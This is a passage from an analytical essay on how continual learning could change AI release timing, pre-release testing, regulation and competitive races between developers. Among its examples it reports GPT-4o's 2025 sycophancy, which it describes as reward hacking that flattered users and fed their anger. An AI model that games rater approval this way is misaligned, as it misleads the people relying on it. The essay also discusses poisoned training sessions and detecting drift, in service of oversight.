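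Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would catch some harmless requests, and said it accepted this to release the model "both safely and quickly". So a developer can feel pressure to release early even when its models don't learn continually. Here the pressure led Anthropic to block too much, which irritated customers but probably did little harm.

Cost may also have delayed the release. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* quotes a draft post that Anthropic published by accident, in which the company said Mythos was very expensive to run and would have to become much more efficient before any general release. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that a shortage of servers was already causing outages and usage limits for paying customers. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens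 for the Preview. Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50, which is 60% less. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was for security and how much for efficiency.

Anthropic also lost few lessons by delaying, because it doesn't train on business customers' sessions and its models don't learn continuously. Mythos shows how long a leading developer may hold back a model when it mainly loses revenue by waiting. Patel's prediction is about what happens when a developer would also lose many lessons by waiting.

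### Reasons to hold back a model that could be learning

Even with continual learning, a developer might keep its best model to itself, because its chips are limited and any chip serving customers is unavailable for research. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had more capacity. A developer that short of capacity couldn't collect everyone's sessions, so it would do better to choose the customers whose work would improve the model most.

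The risk of copying is another reason to wait. If rivals could recover a quarter of a six-month lead by training on the released model's answers, releasing it would shrink the lead by a month and a half. A longer lead gives rivals more to copy. Anthropic tries to limit this by having Opus 4.8 answer any request that looks like part of a distillation attempt. But waiting only postpones the copying unless the developer has a better model by the time it releases the old one.

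A model that speeds up its developer's research may also be worth more inside the company than outside it. With continual learning, it could learn from the company's researchers, who are expert users and can notice and explain its mistakes. After four months of internal use, it might be much better at AI research but would have learned nothing new about outside customers' work, such as processing freight invoices. A developer that expects most of its future progress to come from automated research might consider that worthwhile.

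Finally, an early release can go so badly that the developer loses more learning than it would have by releasing late. About a week after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, citing the danger of jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the ban would have applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone. It restored access about two weeks later and said it would let federal authorities test future models before release.

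Developers can release a model to a few customers before releasing it to everyone. Anthropic's security partners used Mythos Preview on real software for two months before the public got Fable 5. If the model had been able to learn from that work, Anthropic could have collected difficult, well-checked sessions without exposing the model to millions of strangers. Continual learning might therefore lead developers to deploy models earlier, but to fewer customers. This would fit Patel's claim that developers will want their smartest models in use sooner, and it would be less dangerous than an early public launch. However, the large organisations the developer selected would benefit first from what the model learned, and smaller businesses, such as a furniture importer, would have to wait.

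### What a test covers when the weights change every day

Developers test a model before release on the assumption that people will use the version they tested. Testing takes time, and even the quick review of Mythos Preview before internal use took 24 hours. The model's system card runs to more than 240 pages and covers trials with biologists, attempts by outside experts to misuse the model, and studies of its internal workings. If a model's weights changed daily, a new version would replace the tested one before most of these studies could finish.

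The old results would still be informative, because Tuesday's model is nearly the same as Monday's, but small changes add up. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice on 5% of 1,000 difficult test questions, and each daily update raises that rate by 0.05 percentage points. That adds one failure every two days, which is far too few to distinguish from chance, but after 100 days the model fails 100 questions instead of 50. A developer that compares each version only with the one before may never notice the increase, so it should also compare each version with the original.

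More tests bring more false alarms. If a developer runs 100 tests on each daily update, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will have to investigate about one false alarm a day. Under pressure to keep up with a rival, its staff might start to ignore the alarms.

If models learn separately for each customer, the number of models also grows. A developer with 10,000 business clients could have 10,000 sets of weights, each changing differently, and contracts might bar it from viewing the sessions that changed them. Storing the lessons in notes instead wouldn't fully avoid the problem, since notes also affect how a model behaves.

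Alignment, the work of giving a model good aims and conduct, also becomes harder when the model keeps changing. Patel knows of little research on how to guarantee that such a model won't become deceptive or easier to jailbreak. He compares the task to raising children, who meet bad influences in the world and have to rely on the values they grew up with. The comparison is not very reassuring, because some children turn out badly even though parents have only a few to watch.

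### How user feedback changed GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophancy is a form of reward hacking, because sycophantic models exploit quirks in the people who rate their answers instead of giving better answers.

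According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not estimate how much each change contributed.

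Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. The user trial couldn't easily have caught the sycophancy, because it largely measured approval, and training had just made the model better at winning approval.

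OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat faults such as deception or an unreliable personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the numerical results are good. It planned to give more weight to people who test a model by hand, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes all add work before a release. A team that updates a model five times a year can manage that, but one that updates it every day would have to automate most of the work.

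OpenAI retrained GPT-4o periodically rather than continuously, making five major updates in about a year. The large differences between versions probably made the fault easier to spot, because millions of people could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used a few days earlier. If the same change had happened gradually over three months of daily updates, each version might have received slightly better ratings than the last, and nobody would have had an obvious moment to complain.

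### Four ways to check a changing model

The most direct approach is to test every update automatically, as Cursor does before each new checkpoint. This catches sudden faults that somebody has thought to test for. It wouldn't have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI didn't yet have a test for it.

A developer could make these tests more thorough by holding each update back for, say, two weeks. Meanwhile, the model would keep learning from sessions with the version already in use. Customers would always have a model two weeks behind the newest one, but the developer wouldn't fall further behind each month. This would hurt the developer much less than delaying the first release, when a model has no customers to learn from. It would work poorly for methods like Cursor's, though, because they need reactions to the latest version.

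Another approach is to limit how far a model may change. Limits on behaviour make more sense than limits on the weights, because the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its effect. Takehi and colleagues raised a small model's score on a mathematics test sixfold by changing 0.016% of its weights. One limit on behaviour would be to reject any update that made the model more likely than the original version to help with a cyberattack. A developer could also keep the shared weights fixed and confine learning to small add-ons, which would make the changes easier to inspect and remove but would restrict what the model could learn.

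When a fault gets through the checks, the developer can go back to an earlier version. OpenAI could do this within about a day because it had a recent version that it trusted. With continual learning, a developer that discovers a fault a month after it began would lose a month of useful lessons by going back. That would set it back as much as a month's delay, so a developer in a close race would be tempted to patch the fault instead. If it had kept the sessions behind each update and could identify the bad ones, it could reduce the loss by retraining without them. Going back also doesn't help people who have already acted on bad advice.

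Patel suggests that governments inspect AI developers monthly or quarterly, and stop treating the moment between training and deployment as special. Inspectors could look for slow drift and check whether the developer's own tests still worked. But if faults arise at random times, the average fault would go 15 days before a monthly inspection, or about 45 days before a quarterly one. ChatGPT's users made OpenAI's mistake obvious in two days. Inspections are better suited to faults that users don't notice or don't mind.

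These methods cover different weaknesses, so a careful developer would use several. METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework with lighter tests at some trigger points and full evaluations at others. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the triggers in Anthropic's policy at the time, which called for full testing after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of fine-tuning. Six months would be a reasonable interval for a model updated a few times a year, but a model that learned every day could go through about 180 versions in that time.

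### How regulators treat updates

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models both before and after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that when the original developer keeps training a model, it legally remains the same model, however much it changes. If a model learned daily for five years, the developer's duties would continue for all five. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that customers who adapt a model take on a developer's obligations only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The furniture importer's add-on would use far less than that.

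The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply. Developers who follow it run light tests at chosen points, which they can define by time, computing power or stage of development, and carry out a full risk assessment before release. They must repeat the full assessment if the case for considering the model safe enough has materially weakened, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do or tends to do. If the developer caused the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the update.

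The Code also requires a new report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months. A developer can skip the report if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is at least as safe as a model that has already passed. Developers don't have to repeat parts of an old assessment that still apply, which should make frequent updates less burdensome.

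How this would work for daily learning depends on what counts as a material change. Each day's update may be too small to matter, yet together they could make the model very different by the end of the month. If a developer judged each update separately, it might never have to do a full assessment between its six-monthly reports. If regulators counted the total change since the last assessment, the developer would have to stop and reassess whenever that total became material. The Code's light tests could measure the total, but the Code sets no numerical threshold for it.

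The main state law in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The largest developers must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial, which gives them considerable freedom to set that threshold themselves. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries matter for models like Mythos Preview, which a company can use internally long before the public has access.

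SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, so the law may not cover them. A model that kept learning would keep adding to its total and could cross the threshold long after its release, without any sudden change in what it could do.

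Medical regulators have the most developed system for approving changes in advance. In 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to accept a predetermined change control plan along with an application to sell a medical device. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make, such as retraining the software on scans from new types of machine. It explains how the company will collect the data, retrain the software and test it, what results the software must achieve, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

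In its guidance, the FDA also asks whether each change will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals, a distinction similar to that between pooled and per-customer learning. A plan like this could work for an AI assistant that only does accounts, but it would be much harder to write for a general model, because nobody can list everything the model might learn from millions of users or choose a test for each. A developer could still commit in advance to limits on a few dangerous abilities and let the rest of the model change.

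### Whether it is too early to regulate

Patel thinks it would be a mistake for governments to lock in safety rules now. He argues that most proposals assume a developer trains a model, tests it and then deploys it, and that nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year. Rules designed for models that don't change after release might become useless or even harmful. For example, a law that required a month of testing before any change to a model's weights would effectively ban daily weight updates, and developers might respond by moving as much learning as possible into notes, which the law wouldn't cover.

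Patel's criticism applies best to laws that only require a test before the first release. The European rules continue to apply after release, and the Code refers to changes in what a model can do, whether they come from new weights, new tools or more computing power. Developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a change in how they build models makes those frameworks inadequate. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary written before Patel's essay, argues that the Code gives developers a strong incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. Technical details are also easier to revise in a code than in a law.

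Patel could fairly reply that the Code still expects developers to complete a full assessment before they ship a material change. That rule is sensible for a model updated a few times a year, but nobody has yet tried it on a powerful general model that learns every day. It could prove unworkable, or it could never require an assessment because no single update counts as material.

Waiting also has drawbacks. In June, the US government used export controls to address a concern about Fable 5, and the model became unavailable to every customer for two weeks. An established procedure for reviewing models might have resolved this concern before release, or with less disruption afterwards.

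Patel's own proposal would also need legislation to work. To find drift, inspectors would need legal access to dated copies of models and records of what went into each update, and developers would have to keep both. If governments waited until continual learning was widespread, the early versions might already be gone. Requirements to keep such records, report serious incidents and admit inspectors would be useful whether models learn through weights, notes or some method not yet invented, so his objection applies less to them than to detailed rules about testing.

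Monthly inspections also wouldn't replace a check before the first release. Later updates may change a model gradually, but the first release gives millions of people access to it at once. If the model can find unknown flaws in every major operating system, criminals could do a great deal of damage with it on the first day.

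## What competition and lock-in do to investment in safety

The sixth premise is that a developer that feels pressure to release early will cut back on safety, giving it less money, computing power, staff and time than it would if models didn't learn from their users. The developer could instead hire more testers, or give them more chips, and still keep to its schedule. Which it does depends largely on how far ahead it is and how much it would lose by coming second. Two mathematical models of technology races help explain how these two factors interact.

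### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, using the winner's own s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because they never build their AIs.

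In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Among companies, e can stand for how much a developer loses by coming second.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can choose safety up to that level and still win. If e is 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance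 of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 allows 0.75, or a 25% chance.

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also work out the equilibrium when the teams know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, all n teams choose s = µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. In both cases s can't exceed 1. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

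| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. Having fewer teams also reduces it here, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. The danger is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but once they know their own, learning everyone else's can reduce the danger if enmity is low.

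These percentages aren't forecasts. Doubling µ to 2, which makes capability matter more and carelessness less, cuts the 67% for two bitter rivals with full information to 42%. The model also has only one race, in which every precaution slows developers down. Real developers release one version after another, and some of their safety work wins customers, such as a furniture importer who wants an assistant that doesn't reveal its suppliers' prices to competitors. But the formula Δ/e is useful here because continual learning would probably increase both the lead and the harm from losing.

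### When a laggard is more dangerous than an equal

The size of a lead has more complicated effects if the follower can act before the leader has finished. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two countries racing to use a risky technology. In each period, each country can wait and learn more or deploy a version of the technology. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a country its best chance of winning, but also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

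A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a developer that is behind may behave differently from one that is level with its rival. Suppose a disaster does 1 unit of harm to each side, losing the race does e units to the loser, and winning does none to the winner. The developer that is behind will lose if it waits. If it deploys a crude version now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of losing. Its expected harm is 0.1 + 0.7e if it deploys and e if it waits, so it deploys when e is above about 0.33.

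If the laggard catches up, it can build an equally effective version that it understands better, with a 29% chance of winning and only a 1% chance of disaster. Waiting also becomes more attractive, because it now gives the laggard an even chance of winning. The expected loss is 0.01 + 0.35e from deploying and 0.5e from waiting, so deploying is the better choice when e is above about 0.07.

If e is 0.2, the laggard waits but equals take the small risk, so a close race is more dangerous. If e is 0.5, the laggard takes the large risk, and it would be more careful if it caught up. Stafford and colleagues prove a similar result for certain ranges of risk and research speed. A gap is more dangerous than a tie only if enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with what it has. A laggard with little chance of winning usually gives up. In the example, if its chance were 2% instead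 of 20%, it would deploy only if e were above 0.83. A leader that sees a capable laggard about to gamble may also take more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

They also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one of their simulations, with e at 0.3, both countries always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. If the chance is slightly higher, the laggard holds back and the total risk falls. A developer might similarly test updates less thoroughly before releasing them because it has become better at withdrawing bad ones.

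The draft concerns countries seeking a military advantage, and its results describe the safest equilibrium in each situation, so real races could be less safe. Stafford and colleagues also warn against reading it as advice to help either the leader or the laggard, since reducing enmity may work better. For most companies, coming second is unpleasant but survivable, which suggests that close races are usually more dangerous than lopsided ones, although a developer that expects to go bankrupt has much less reason to be careful.

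### Three stages of a race with continual learning

Continual learning could make coming second worse, because the winner's model would keep improving and its customers would become harder to win over. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if this raised e, which measures how bad it is to lose, from 0.4 to 0.8 while the lead stayed at 0.2, the level of safety the leader could maintain would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. If learning from customers also tripled the lead to 0.6, that level would instead rise to 0.75. But the higher stakes would affect developers from the start, while a lead from customers' sessions might take years to build.

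The contest for early users is therefore probably the worst stage for safety. The developers are nearly level, and most customers haven't chosen one yet. The developers may also be giving away future profits to attract customers. In the earlier example of switching costs, a developer loses $540 on each importer in the first year. With 100,000 importers, that is $54 million it can't spend on anything else. The largest developers can raise that much easily, so they would be more likely to save time than money, for example by shortening their tests.

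Competition for customers should protect the safety work that benefits those customers and make developers more likely to cut the work that protects everybody else. An importer can find out within weeks whether an assistant handles freight correctly, but it can't tell whether the same model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and it has little financial reason to ask.

Once a developer has a settled lead, it can be more cautious, because its current model can keep learning from customers while it spends months checking the next one. But it could also neglect safety, just as the leader in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model of competition with data may stop improving its product and collect profits. The leader may also never feel secure, since leads in AI have been short. A developer that expects a rival's breakthrough next month will behave much as it did in the first stage.

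The danger could rise again if a laggard makes a last attempt to catch up. Suppose a developer's base model is as good as the leader's, but the leader's assistants have learned from two years of work in accounts departments. The laggard would need to do something dramatic to persuade those customers to switch, so it might remove safeguards that irritate users, or train on new sessions every day without checking whether somebody had planted bad lessons in them. Continual learning could produce many laggards like this, because good base models are much easier to obtain than private experience.

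This stage would be less dangerous if models specialised, as Patel predicts. A developer that had lost the market for accounting could still lead in shipping or medicine, so it would have less reason to risk everything to catch up in accounting.

### What captive customers do to safety spending

Switching costs help a supplier keep its customers whether it is careful or careless. In the earlier example, a switching cost of $600 keeps the importer with its supplier even when a rival's model is worth $400 more. If the supplier fell behind because it spent four extra months testing a new model, the delay would cost it little. But the supplier could also save money by cutting its testing. If the importer expected the resulting errors to cost it $400, it would still stay.

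Captive customers also bring in money that could pay for safety. An extra $600 a year from each of a million customers would be $600 million a year, enough for a very large research programme. But the developer's owners might prefer to keep the money, so how much goes to safety depends largely on who controls the company.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally appoint a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. This unusual structure would make it easier for Anthropic's leaders to sacrifice profit for safety, but the duty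 to balance interests doesn't require them to spend a minimum amount on safety.

Dominance can also give a company a selfish reason to be careful. If a serious accident turned the public against AI, a developer with 80% of the market would lose far more sales than one with 5%. The smaller developer might therefore be more willing to risk the whole industry's reputation.

On the other hand, some of the pressure on developers to behave well comes from people who can go elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers sometimes have the same effect. Lock-in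 would weaken customers' influence, though employees could still leave.

Developers might find it easier to agree on safety rules if there were fewer of them. Three companies form three pairs that have to trust each other, while ten form 45. Inspectors could also watch three companies more closely than ten.

But a government may find it hard to act against a company that its economy depends on. When the US government's restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for two weeks in June, customers could use other models. If one developer's assistants had years of private experience in most companies' accounts departments, withdrawing them could disrupt payments across the country, and officials would hesitate to order it. They would also have fewer rivals to compare the company with, so they might not learn that a fault it called unavoidable could be fixed.

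### What developers have done under competition

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment partly because of competition. In 2023 it promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, the day it began using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it plans to do whatever other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it can't commit to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own.

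Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives the main reason, which is that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, US politics had turned against regulation, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. For example, RAND, a research organisation, had described the highest of its security standards as "currently not possible".

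Anthropic still emphasized competition when it explained itself to the press. Semafor quotes an executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals would continue and its influence would shrink. But the company acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. It also says it has so far been able to introduce, on its own and at "reasonable costs", the safeguards its old policy required. It therefore gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become too burdensome, not because it already was. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. Many of them now expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing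 that would interfere much with its business plans.

Some of the new commitments, which apply to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, depend on Anthropic's position in the race. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards. In a close race against a careless rival, where Armstrong and colleagues would expect safety to be lowest, neither commitment applies, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

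Ten months earlier, OpenAI had said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. The conditions don't let OpenAI simply copy the least careful developer, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

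A risk taken by one lagging developer could become a problem for the whole industry. If a struggling developer released a dangerous model without filters, OpenAI could consider relaxing some of its own safeguards, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors wouldn't apply.

Trailing developers do seem to have weaker safety practices, though not consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which has led the field. But Meta, which has also trailed, rose from sixth place to fourth. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own controls. It's also unclear from a grade whether a company had weak practices because it was behind or because it had never given safety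 much priority.

Figures on safety spending would be better evidence, but there are few. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI's risks, but that phrase is too vague to show whether the share has changed. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

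Budgets would also leave out the sales a company loses by delaying a model. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth from its third-quarter level, releasing it a month later would cost the company more than $500 million in sales. Paying 400 researchers $1 million each for a year would cost less, at $400 million. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a company may delay a model for several reasons at once.

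Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His view is informed, but he is only one former employee, and he was describing the companies' priorities, not how much they spent on safety.

In November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, critics turned this into a public campaign. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to attract investors, and having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting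 AI to develop faster. The Center for AI Safety, the research and advocacy organisation behind *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), also signed.

The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, but "quietly" is unfair, since the company announced the new policy and explained its reasons at length. Amodei's essay at the end of November addresses the main accusation, though he didn't frame it as a reply. He accepts that leading the field also speeds it up, and says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension. He argues that the company's record still supports its strategy, because a leader can put more pressure on others to improve.

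None of this isolates an effect of continual learning. The leading general models weren't learning continuously when these companies changed their policies, and the companies would have faced rivalry, costs and political problems anyway. Their conduct shows that competition can weaken safety commitments, but it supports the sixth premise only if continual learning would intensify that competition.

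### Proposals to slow down together

If the race makes developers less careful, the obvious remedy is for them to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a version of this in three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

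Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. He said that some forms of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him within hours. Agreements between rivals to improve their products more slowly are suspect under competition law, since customers may end up paying more for less. Trent also objects that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" for the companies already there. Lock-in would make this objection stronger, because during a slowdown the leaders' assistants could keep learning their customers' habits while newcomers waited to launch.

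The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord like this can spread good practices, but a developer can abandon it after falling behind, when its restraint matters most.

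In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that these measures don't go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the United States' lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement.

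An agreement that covers only some developers can also make outsiders more dangerous. If American companies slowed down for longer than their lead over Chinese ones, Chinese companies that had no hope of catching up could become capable rivals. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain that might prevent this. The leader shares other technical discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the risky technology. When the prize is large, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leading AI developer could offer its rivals some of what its models had learned from deployment, if its customers consented. That would make the rivals less desperate but reduce the developer's own advantage.

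Any agreement also needs a measure of progress that covers continual learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed "common limits" based on several measurements, including pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly pre-trained model predicts text. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning. It also wouldn't reflect what a model learned from customers after release. If pretraining loss were the only limit, a developer could stay within it for a year while its deployed model became far more capable, and would have even more reason to compete for the users its model learned from. To prevent this, the agreement would also have to limit, or at least regularly test, models already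 in use.
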